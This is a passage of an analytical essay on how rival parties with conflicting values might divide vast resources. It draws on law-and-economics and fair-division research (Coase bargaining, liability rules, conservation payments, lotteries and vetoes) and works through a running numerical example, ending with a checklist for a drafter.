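B's deposit would have to be very large. Suppose c is 0.4 and B accepts 69.4 percent of the resources in return for giving up the use, then secretly resumes it. Its share is now worth 0.833 to it instead of 0.5. If inspectors catch B and return only the extra 19.4 percent to A, B still has half the resources and the use, worth 0.707, so it gains from cheating. Even if inspectors always catch cheating, deterring B requires that it expect to fall to a quarter of the resources, forfeiting about 44 percent of the total. If B would lose its entire share when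 caught, cheating still pays unless the chance of detection is at least 40 percent. In general, that chance must be at least c, so the uses that are hardest to give up also need the most inspection.

*Counterfactual trust* is confidence that the other side wouldn't have done the same thing without payment. Victoria gains nothing if Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, and even Paul may not know whether he was. Ord thinks contracts can't solve this and long agreements make it worse, because nobody can predict what a person would otherwise have done many years later. He suggests short agreements between friends or people of known character. A permanent division among rivals is nearly the opposite, so A should be wary of paying B to give up a use that B might have abandoned within a century.

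### Paying or forbidding

Calabresi and Melamed set out three ways for the law to treat a right once it has decided who holds it:

| Rule | How someone else can end the right | In a division |
|---|---|---|
| Property rule | By buying it at a price the holder accepts | A must meet B's price |
| Liability rule | By paying a price that an official sets | A can stop the use by paying B's assessed loss |
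| Inalienability | Not at all, since the holder may not sell | No payment can change the rule |

Under a property rule, officials don't have to estimate anything, because B names its own price. But if the baseline is an unrestricted split, B can demand nearly everything. Under a liability rule, a judge who finds that c is 0.2 would set B's share at 78.1 percent, leaving A with a share worth 0.468 to it. But if the judge mistakenly puts c at 0.1, B's share is 61.7 percent, which is worth 0.628 to B, less than the 0.707 it had before. Calabresi and Melamed describe the same problem for a government that takes land for a park and can't tell whether an owner who asks for more than his neighbours is sentimental about his land or just bargaining.

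Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons for forbidding a sale altogether. One is that the sale may harm many third parties. If Taney sells his land to a polluter, all his neighbours suffer, and they would struggle to organise a joint offer to stop him. Another is a kind of harm they call a *moralism*. Marshall may be unhappy because somebody else has sold a kidney or sold himself into slavery, and no official can put an acceptable price on that unhappiness, so the state has to ignore the harm or ban the sale.

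A's objection to B's use is often a moralism, so this argument favours a limit over a payment when no one can estimate D, the harm the use does to A. But A could still buy B out without an estimate of D, because the price depends only on what B loses. The stronger reason to forbid a use is that it has victims. If a limit protects minds that B has created, A must not be able to sell B permission to torment them, because A might accept a price that suits A while the victims get none of it.

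Payment is easier to defend when the use has no victims and B has a fair claim to continue it. If A merely dislikes B's architecture, A should pay B to change it or put up with it. A ban would make B give it up without compensation to suit A's taste.

### When several parties object

Coase's examples have one farmer and one rancher. If many parties object to the same use, each benefits when the use stops, whether or not that party helped to pay. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, model this in two stages. Each party first decides independently whether to take part in the bargaining, and those who take part then bargain without friction. They find that the outcome can range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and that even tiny costs of taking part can prevent the efficient outcome.

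Suppose three parties would each gain 10 if B gave up a use, and B asks for 12. Together they would pay up to 30, so the deal is well worth making. Any two of them can afford it, but one alone can't. If only one other party joins the talks, your joining makes the deal possible and gains you 4, which is 10 minus your half of the price. If both of the others join, they will pay without you, so joining costs you 4, your third of the price. If each party joins with probability two thirds, joining and staying out are equally good for each of them. At least two parties then join 74 percent of the time, and otherwise the use continues.

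With six objectors and the same price, each joins only about 27 percent of the time, and the chance of a deal falls to 52 percent, even though the group would now pay up to 60. Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, likewise summarises Dixit and Olson's result as a probability of efficiency that falls as the number of players rises.

*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports a laboratory test of the two-stage game. Groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson predicted, especially when the groups were large. Letting players talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate.

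The theory also depends on what counts as voluntary. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) explain that Dixit and Olson's players can commit to ignoring all offers, but then cannot make offers themselves. They find the first assumption uncontroversial and the second more debatable. Their example shows that the problem can remain even when those who pay can exclude others. Two families on an island both want an electricity cable. If they share the cost of a good one, each gains 8. But if one family refuses to contribute, the other buys a cheaper cable alone and later sells it access. The family that refused then gains 10, while the family that bought the cable gains 5.

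A drafter can avoid most of this by collecting the payment before the parties receive their shares. If six parties object to B's use, the drafter takes B's price out of all six shares at once, so nobody can wait for the others to pay. Calabresi and Melamed describe a similar "benefits tax" for a town that wants a park. But the drafter has to decide how much each party owes. If parties who object more pay more, everyone has a reason to understate their objection, whereas a free ban gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. An equal charge avoids both problems, but it makes some parties pay for a change they hardly care about.

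### Paying an owner not to sell

B can also profit from a use it doesn't want to carry on itself, by offering its share to someone the others fear. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) starts from the case of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia didn't want the missiles but feared that other countries would buy them. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid, another $350 million for dismantling weapons and $200 million more from President Clinton. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt.

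Jehiel and colleagues work out how a seller in this position could make the most money. The seller asks every potential buyer for a payment. If one refuses while the rest agree, the seller gives the weapon to whichever buyer the refuser fears most. If everyone pays and the weapon would harm the others more than it would benefit any owner, the seller keeps it.

Suppose three countries each value the weapon at 5. Each would suffer a harm of 4 if one particular rival got it and 3 if the other did. Any country that owns it therefore causes the others a total harm of 7, which is more than the weapon is worth to the owner. The seller can keep the weapon and charge each country just under 4, the most harm it could suffer. This brings in almost 12, more than twice what the weapon is worth to any of them.

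Each country pays because refusing would be worse whatever the others do. They would all be better off if they refused together, but any of them could then buy the weapon for slightly less than 5. The strategy requires the seller to commit to carrying out the threat. It can also fail if the countries can pay each other to stay out.

When everyone's values are known, this method still leads to the efficient outcome. The weapon goes unsold if a sale would do more harm than good, but the objectors end up poorer. When buyers' values are private, Jehiel and colleagues find that the seller may also sell too often or too rarely.

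In a division of resources, B could offer part of its share to a party that tortures minds, then collect payments from everyone who objects in return for withdrawing the offer. This is another reason for limits on use to bind later owners, since the new owner then could not use that share for torture and B would have no threat to make.

### Why a buyer delays

Even a single willing buyer may fail to pay in time. Harstad (2013), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, studies goods that a buyer wants only to preserve, such as a rainforest. The buyer is satisfied as long as the forest stands, and would rather pay next year than this year.

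In his model, the buyer decides each year whether to buy the forest, and if it doesn't, the seller decides whether to cut the forest down. If the seller is sure the buyer will pay next year, it will wait, but then the buyer has no need to pay this year. The buyer would rather pay at once if the seller expects never to be paid, because the seller would then cut. When the price is high enough to be worth waiting for, no predictable plan is stable, so each side has to act at random.

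Suppose cutting is worth 1 to the seller, losing the forest would cost the buyer 3, and the price is 2. If both value a payoff next year at 90 percent of the same payoff now, Harstad's formulas give an 11 percent chance each year that the buyer buys and, if it doesn't, a 17 percent chance that the seller cuts. The forest survives in only 43 percent of cases, even though both sides would be better off trading than letting the seller cut. The chance of survival falls to a third as both sides become more patient, which is discouraging for parties that plan over millions of years.

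Harstad compares this with the legend of the last king of Rome, who declined to buy nine books of prophecy. The woman selling them burned three and asked the same price for the remaining six. When he laughed, she burned three more, and he then paid the full price for the last three. In a more recent case, villagers in the Solomon Islands agreed to protect dolphins for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900 dolphins.

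In the model, a seller gains nothing by investing to make the forest more valuable to the buyer, because the buyer becomes correspondingly less likely to pay. But an investment that makes the forest more profitable to cut, such as a logging road, raises the seller's expected income by more than the extra profit from logging. B would similarly gain by preparing for the use A objects to, and A would gain nothing by waiting.

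These results depend on the buyer being able to stay away from the negotiations. Harstad notes that if the buyer had to meet the seller, they would agree immediately. Parties drawing up a division are already negotiating, so they can avoid the delay by settling the payment before anyone takes control of a share. If they leave it for later, A can put off paying as long as B has not begun the use.

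Paying B in full at the start makes cheating harder to punish, because B already has the money. A could instead pay B rent for each period in which B gives up the use, and stop paying if B resumes it. Harstad finds that renting suffers from the same delays as buying, though it can be better when guarding the forest would be expensive for the buyer. But across a galaxy, A could learn about a breach up to 100,000 years late, so regular payments make sense only between parties that live close together.

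### Paying for plans that nobody had

A party that expects to be paid for giving up a use has a reason to take up a use it otherwise wouldn't. Ord imagines someone who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Coase admits that the rancher might enlarge his herd before negotiating, but points out that this wouldn't change how many cattle he eventually keeps. The farmer would still have to pay him more.

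In the running example, suppose B has no interest in the use but persuades everyone that giving it up would reduce the value of its share by 20 percent. If the baseline is an unrestricted split, B gets 78.1 percent of the resources instead of half. The lie raises B's utility from 0.707 to 0.884 and lowers A's from 0.707 to 0.468. B would gain even if it had to spend a fifth of all the resources on making the plan look genuine, since its remaining 58 percent would give it a utility of about 0.76.

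Ord doubts that this problem would make moral trade harmful overall. He argues that if people thought offering to pay made things worse, they would stop offering. This is convincing when one buyer bears all the consequences, but less so when there are many buyers, because each buyer's offer encourages new plans that other objectors will also have to pay to prevent. An offer can therefore benefit the party that makes it and still be bad for objectors as a group.

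The drafter can help identify invented plans by using the earlier check for threats, which is whether B would want the use if A didn't mind it. The drafter can also refuse to pay for any use that began after the talks did. But a party that foresees the talks will start its use early, and honest parties with plans for the distant future would get nothing for giving them up.

### Forests and inflated baselines

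Governments and companies already pay people not to cut down forests, and there is evidence that payment can change what people do. *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial in Uganda that offered forest owners in 60 villages about $28 a year for each hectare they left intact. Over two years, tree cover fell by 4.2 percent in those villages, compared with 9.1 percent in 61 villages without the offer.

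Most schemes have no such comparison group, so the payer has to estimate how much forest would have disappeared without the money, and sellers of conservation benefit from a high estimate. Harstad describes Norway's contract with Guyana, which paid $5 for each ton of carbon dioxide Guyana kept out of the air, measured from a baseline that the two governments partly negotiated. Guyana had been losing about 0.03 percent of its forest a year. The governments set the baseline at 0.275 percent, halfway between that rate and a much higher average for developing countries, so Guyana could earn money without reducing its deforestation.

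Norway had a reason to agree to a generous baseline. Without one, a country that has always protected its forests would receive nothing, and might start logging in order to qualify. The contract also cut payments well before deforestation reached the baseline. Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019) estimated that the programme reduced Guyana's loss of tree cover by about 35 percent, and found that losses rose again after the payments ended. The payments therefore seem to have protected some forest despite the generous baseline.

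Many private projects have a worse record. West and colleagues (2023, *Science*) compared 26 forest projects in six countries with similar areas that had no project, and found that most had not significantly reduced deforestation. The developers of the 18 projects with enough information had expected to generate 89 million carbon credits by 2020, each representing a ton of carbon dioxide. West and colleagues estimated that only about 6 percent of these credits matched real reductions. Verra, an organisation that certifies such projects, disputed their choice of comparison areas. But even if the true share were several times higher, most of the credits would still have paid for forest that was never going to disappear.

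Forests are an easier case than galaxies because satellites can photograph them and they can usually be compared with similar forests nearby. If B controls the only galaxy of its kind, nobody can observe what B would have done without payment. So a drafter should rely on B's past conduct, as with threats, rather than on forecasts.

### Britain's payment to slave owners

When the British Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate slave owners, roughly 40 percent of what the government spent in a year. The Act covered about 800,000 enslaved people, so owners received about £25 per person. The enslaved people received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838, so their labor was also part of the owners' compensation.

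One objection is that Parliament paid the wrong people. Ralph Waldo Emerson made this objection in *Boston Hymn* (1863), a poem for American emancipation: "Who is the owner? The slave is owner, / And ever was. Pay him." In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, Parliament treated the owners as holding a right that the state could end by paying a price it had set. If people have an inalienable right not to be enslaved, the owners had no such right to sell, and any debt was owed by them to the people they had enslaved.

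The payment may have been the fastest way to end slavery. Slave owners and their allies had seats and influence in Parliament, and might have delayed a bill that gave them nothing. The enslaved would have suffered most from the delay. If the payment brought freedom forward by several years, it could have been worth making even though the owners didn't deserve it. But nobody can observe how long abolition would have taken without it, which is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust again.

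Payment also requires someone willing to sell. In 1862 Abraham Lincoln offered federal money to the slave states that had stayed in the Union if they would gradually free their slaves, and they turned him down.

A drafter faces the same choice if B's use involves tormenting minds B has created. B has no good claim to payment if an authority can enforce a ban. Otherwise, A may have to pay B to stop, but the deal can also provide for the victims. In the running example, with c at 0.4 and the lottery as the baseline, B needs 69.4 percent of the resources to accept the deal. If the minds it would have tormented receive 10 percent to live on, A keeps 20.6 percent. That share is worth 0.454 to A, far more than the 0.1 it expects from the lottery.

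## Choosing between a split, a shared policy and a lottery

If the use matters enough to B, A can't persuade B to give it up by offering a larger share. Suppose any share is worth 60 percent less to B without the use, so that c is 0.6. Without the use, even all the resources would be worth only 0.4 to B, less than the 0.5 it expects from the lottery. Divisions that allow the use also fail, whether or not the shares are equal. To check whether any division would work, a drafter can find the smallest share each party would accept, first with the use allowed and then with it forbidden. If the two parties' shares add up to more than 100 percent in both cases, they need something other than a division.

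### What fair-division theory can promise

Researchers in fair division look for divisions that are fair whatever the parties want. Most assume own-share preferences, but in *Externalities in Cake Cutting* (2013), Brânzei, Procaccia and Zhang let each party care about everyone's piece. They write V_ij for the value party i gets from party j's piece. A's total value is V_AA from its own piece plus V_AB from B's piece. With own-share preferences, V_AB is always zero.

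They call a division among n parties *proportional* if each party gets at least 1/n of the value of its favourite division, and *swap envy-free* if no party would gain by swapping pieces with another. They prove that if no values are negative, two parties can always meet both standards with a single cut.

A version of "I cut, you choose" shows why. A cuts the cake into two pieces so that it doesn't mind who gets which, and B then decides. Neither wants to swap. A's values for the two possible allocations add up to its value for owning everything plus its value for B owning everything. If no value is negative, that sum is at least as large as the value of A's favourite division. Since A values the two allocations equally, it gets at least half of that value. B picks the allocation it prefers, so by the same reasoning it gets at least half the value of its own favourite division.

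The argument breaks down if A is harmed by what B receives. Suppose A's value is s − D(1 − s), where s is its share, and B's value is 1 − s. A's favourite division gives it everything, which is worth 1, so a proportional division has to satisfy

s − D(1 − s) ≥ 0.5, which means s ≥ (0.5 + D)/(1 + D)

B needs A's share, s, to be at most 0.5. A needs more than half whenever D is above zero, and 72 percent if D is 0.8, so no proportional division exists. Brânzei and colleagues acknowledge that negative values invalidate some of their results, and mention that Coca-Cola suffers when Pepsi gets the best advertising slots.

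This is weaker evidence against dividing than it looks, because an equal split and an even lottery are both worth 0.5 − 0.5D to A. Proportionality fails because it requires more than the lottery is worth.

Other researchers have lowered the standard for similar reasons. Mishra, Padala and Gujar (2022), in *Fair Allocation with Special Externalities*, give an example with two goods and two parties. Each party would lose 100 without one of the goods but only 1 without the other, and they need different goods. Giving each party the good it needs leaves each with 4, but proportionality requires 5.5. They propose comparing a party's result with its average result across the bundles, which here is −45. Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities*, propose a "general fair share", which for two parties is halfway between a party's best and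 worst possible outcomes.

With two parties whose values add up piece by piece, both standards equal the expected value of an even lottery. Cutting and choosing still meets them when some values are negative, as long as the parties can cut the resources anywhere. This doesn't help in the running example, because the first sliver of B's use does all the harm and A's values therefore don't add up that way. The equal split there is swap envy-free, since exchanging halves would leave A with the same −0.093, but A still prefers the lottery.

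### When the resources come in whole items

Patents and exclusive sales territories can't be divided at arbitrary points, so some envy is often unavoidable. The usual standard is *envy-freeness up to one item*, which means that setting aside a single item would remove any one party's envy of another. Parties who care only about their own shares can always reach it. Connor, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities*, prove that parties who care about each other's items sometimes can't. With n parties, the best general guarantee is envy-freeness up to a number of items that grows in proportion to √n, so a hundred times as many parties may require setting aside ten times as many items. This is true even if everyone else minds only what one particular party receives.

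A drafter with only a few parties needn't worry much about this result. Two parties can always reach the one-item standard, and Connor and colleagues leave finding a small counterexample as an open problem. Their proof rules out the standard only for more than about 18,000 parties, though the standard may fail for far fewer.

### One policy for everyone

The parties could also agree on a single policy for everywhere instead of running separate shares. Tomasik's deal between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, worth about 60 to each side instead of 50, is an example. It can remove insects and keep large animals everywhere, whereas a plain split would leave all the insects suffering in the ecologists' half and remove all the large animals from the welfarists' half.

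Both sides can gain from a compromise even when one is stronger. Tomasik also gives an example where the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning. With a tradeoff curve chosen for illustration, Nash bargaining gives the ecologists 88 instead of 80 and the welfarists 34 instead of 20.

For space, he suggests that the parties could agree on a "compromise payload" that every probe would carry, instead of dividing up regions. Nobody could then cheat by settling more than its fair share, because every settlement would follow the same plan. A also wouldn't need to inspect B's galaxies, since B would have none. But the parties would have to agree on how to live as well as on where the borders are, which is much harder, and any mistake in the payload would spread everywhere.

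A shared policy can also include trades between sacred values that don't involve money. Tomasik reports that offering people payment to give up a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise, but that they are more willing to trade one sacred value for another.

If there are many issues to settle, the parties can take turns deciding them. In the procedure Aziz and colleagues propose, each party uses its turn to decide the issue on which its best and worst outcomes are furthest apart. Each party gets at least its general fair share, or would if it could change the decision on one more issue. The shortfall could be serious if a party cares more about one issue, such as whether anyone may torture minds, than about all the others together.

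In the running example, the policy would have to replace the use with a version that A minds less. With equal shares, A would prefer the deal to the lottery if the new version reduced the harm from 0.8 to less than 0.607, and B would accept the deal if the new version reduced the value of B's share by no more than 29 percent.

### Goods that serve two values at once

Sometimes the same resources can satisfy both parties. Forethought gives the example of one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. If they pool their resources to create beings who are both blissful and wise, each group may get nearly everything it wanted. Forethought calls this a *hybrid good*.

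Suppose each party values using all the resources on a hybrid good as much as using a fraction h of them entirely its own way. If nobody objects to anything, the hybrid beats an equal split when h is above 50 percent. In the running example, a hybrid that leaves out the objectionable use only has to beat the lottery. That requires h to be above 25 percent for B and above 1 percent for A, so even a fairly poor hybrid could be better for both than the lottery.

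Good hybrids are probably rare between parties with linear utility and very particular aims, as Forethought's doubts about trade suggest. People's present agreement makes their aims look more compatible than they are. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences both favour better health today. With far more advanced technology, the first might fill the universe with undifferentiated bliss, in minds with hardly any preferences to satisfy, and the second would get almost nothing from that.

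Other hybrids depend on a lucky discovery. Tomasik imagines that somebody finds a way to fit paperclips inside staples, but not the reverse. The agent that wants staples can then offer to include some paperclips in return for more than its original third of the resources. Both agents gain, but an agent that knows of such a design may keep it secret until it is offered good terms, so the drafter should ask about hybrids early.

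### Drawing lots for less

Even if no arrangement works without a lottery, the parties don't have to leave the whole decision to chance. Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin (2021), in *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining*, study procedures in which each party first vetoes some outcomes and a randomly chosen party then picks from the rest. They compare procedures by what each party can guarantee itself, however the others behave.

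With two parties and six outcomes, random dictatorship guarantees each party an even chance of its best or worst outcome. If each party first gets one veto, the guarantee becomes an even chance of its second-best or second-worst outcome. With two vetoes each, it becomes an even chance of the third-best or third-worst. Each added veto therefore removes both the worst and the best remaining outcomes from a party's guarantee. Bogomolnaia and colleagues think vetoes suit decisions such as a lifetime appointment or an expensive infrastructure project, while random dictatorship suits dividing time between activities.

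The running example, with c at 0.6, has five main outcomes:

| Outcome | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A controls everything | 1 | 0 |
| Equal split, use forbidden | 0.707 | 0.283 |
| B controls everything, use forbidden | 0 | 0.4 |
| Equal split, use allowed | −0.093 | 0.707 |
| B controls everything, use allowed | −0.8 | 1 |

If each party has one veto, A strikes out the last row and B strikes out the first. Whoever wins the draw then picks an equal split, with the use forbidden if A wins and allowed if B wins. The coin toss now decides only whether the use is allowed, rather than who gets everything.

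The coin toss is worth 0.307 to A, three times as much as the full lottery. It is worth 0.495 to B, slightly less than the lottery's 0.5. But if the parties raise the probability of allowing the use to 55 percent, A gets 0.267 and B gets 0.516, so both do better than under the lottery. Giving each party two vetoes would leave only the middle row, which is worse than the lottery for both.

The coin toss works because it makes the use as likely as the full lottery would, so A expects the same harm but is certain of half the resources. A gains 0.207 over the lottery however terrible the use is. B accepts a fair coin as long as c is at most 0.586, and needs better odds if c is higher. With D at 0.8, some odds suit both parties whatever c is. Even if B's share would be worthless to it without the use, both prefer any odds between 71 and 76 percent to the lottery. But if B's share would be worthless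 without the use and D is above 1, no odds suit both with equal shares.

The weak point is enforcement. If B loses the toss, it still has half the resources and a strong reason to continue the use, so someone must be able to stop it. A lottery for all the resources would leave the loser with none to misuse.

Vetoes also stop working in large groups. With p outcomes and n parties, each party can have at most (p − 1)/n vetoes, rounded down. If there are at least as many parties as outcomes, as when billions of people choose between a few plans, nobody gets a veto, and the best guarantee is a lottery in which every outcome is equally likely.

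### Bargaining over the odds

The parties still have to agree on the odds. *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) proposes a procedure for two parties who know each other's preferences. The third party who runs it doesn't need to know those preferences. One party offers a set of outcomes. The other either picks one or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first party must choose.

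Suppose A and B use this procedure to choose the probability that the use is allowed, from 0 to 100 percent. If A offers only 0 to 10 percent, B can reply with 90 to 100 percent, and the best A can then choose is 90. If A offers 0 to 50 percent, B can do no better than accept 50, because any reply of the same size would let A choose 50 or less. So they settle on 50 percent. Echenique and Núñez prove that the procedure always leads to a compromise that makes the lower of the two parties' scores as high as possible. A party's score for an outcome is the proportion of all possible outcomes that the party likes no better.

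They also apply it to two people dividing a dollar, who may feel envy when they have less than the other and guilt when they have more. If neither feels very strong guilt, the compromise gives less to the one who feels guiltier, and divides the dollar equally if they feel equally guilty. Envy and guilt are about how much the other person has, while A objects to what B does.

The procedure can handle A's objection because it depends only on how the parties rank the outcomes. But it requires continuous preferences, and A's utility drops suddenly as soon as any of the use begins. Bargaining over probabilities avoids this problem because A's expected utility falls smoothly as the use becomes more likely.

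A bigger drawback is that the compromise ignores what happens if the parties don't agree. At 50 percent, B would do slightly better with the full lottery. A drafter could first ask each party which odds it would refuse. With c at 0.6, both would accept odds from about 51 to 76 percent and would settle near 64 percent, which is worth about 0.20 to A and 0.55 to B. In general, whoever writes the menu of options has a lot of influence over the result.

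*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) describes a different voting method, which suits larger groups. Everyone names a proposed consensus and a fall-back option, and the organiser draws one person at random. If everybody prefers that person's proposal to a lottery over the fall-back options, the group adopts it. Otherwise, the group holds the lottery. This lets the parties try for a shared policy without giving up the lottery, but a single fanatic can block every proposal.

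### Leaving resources unused

If children keep fighting over the one cherry on a cake, their parents can eat the cherry and divide the rest. *Waste Makes Haste* (2015) uses this example to argue that envy-free division becomes easier if the parties may leave something out, such as land that stays open to the public. *Throw One's Cake --- and Have It Too* (2011) shows that discarding part of a cake can also make a fair division more valuable. In one case, it leaves all but two of the parties twice as well off and none worse off.

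If two parties have square-root utility and neither objects to the other's share, they could leave half of the resources idle, divide the rest equally, and still do as well as with an even lottery. It is therefore reasonable to keep a small disputed site, such as the Temple Mount, out of both shares if each side would rather it stay as it is than have the other side rebuild it.

Echenique and Núñez find that waste is never efficient for parties who feel only envy and guilt. If anything is left over, both can take an equal small amount and become richer without changing the gap between them. This argument may not hold if A objects to how B uses its share, because B may put its extra amount to that use. If utility is linear and D is above 1, A loses more from B's extra amount than it gains from its own.

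Leaving resources idle doesn't help in the running example, because B continues the use with any share, and both parties prefer the lottery to getting nothing.

### A checklist for choosing

A drafter can try the options below in order and stop at the first one that every party prefers to the lottery. The earlier options interfere less with what the parties do. Each step ends with its result in the running example, where D is 0.8.

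1. **Set threats aside and find out what happens if the talks fail.** B wants the use for its own sake, so A's objection stands. Without a deal, the parties face an even lottery, worth 0.1 to A and 0.5 to B.
2. **Compare an equal split with the lottery for each party.** The split is worth −0.093 to A, so it fails.
3. **Try unequal shares.** The parties need 106 percent of the resources between them, so this fails too.
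4. **Look for a limit on the use.** If giving up the use costs B no more than 29 percent of its share's value, forbid it and keep the shares equal.
5. **Look for a replacement or a hybrid good.** A and B can keep equal shares if B accepts a version of the use that does A less than 0.607 of harm.
6. **Look for a payment.** Try concessions on other matters first. If A can pay only in shares, it can afford B's price as long as c is just under 50 percent or less.
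7. **Divide the resources and draw lots for the disputed use alone.** With c at 0.6, an equal split with a 55 percent chance of allowing the use is better than the lottery for both parties. This step requires someone who can enforce a ban if B loses.
8. **Draw lots for everything.** A and B should do this only if nobody can enforce a ban. The drafter should also ask whether any party would rather leave everything unused. A would not, but it would if D were above 1, and the lottery would then be something A puts up with because B won't agree to anything better.
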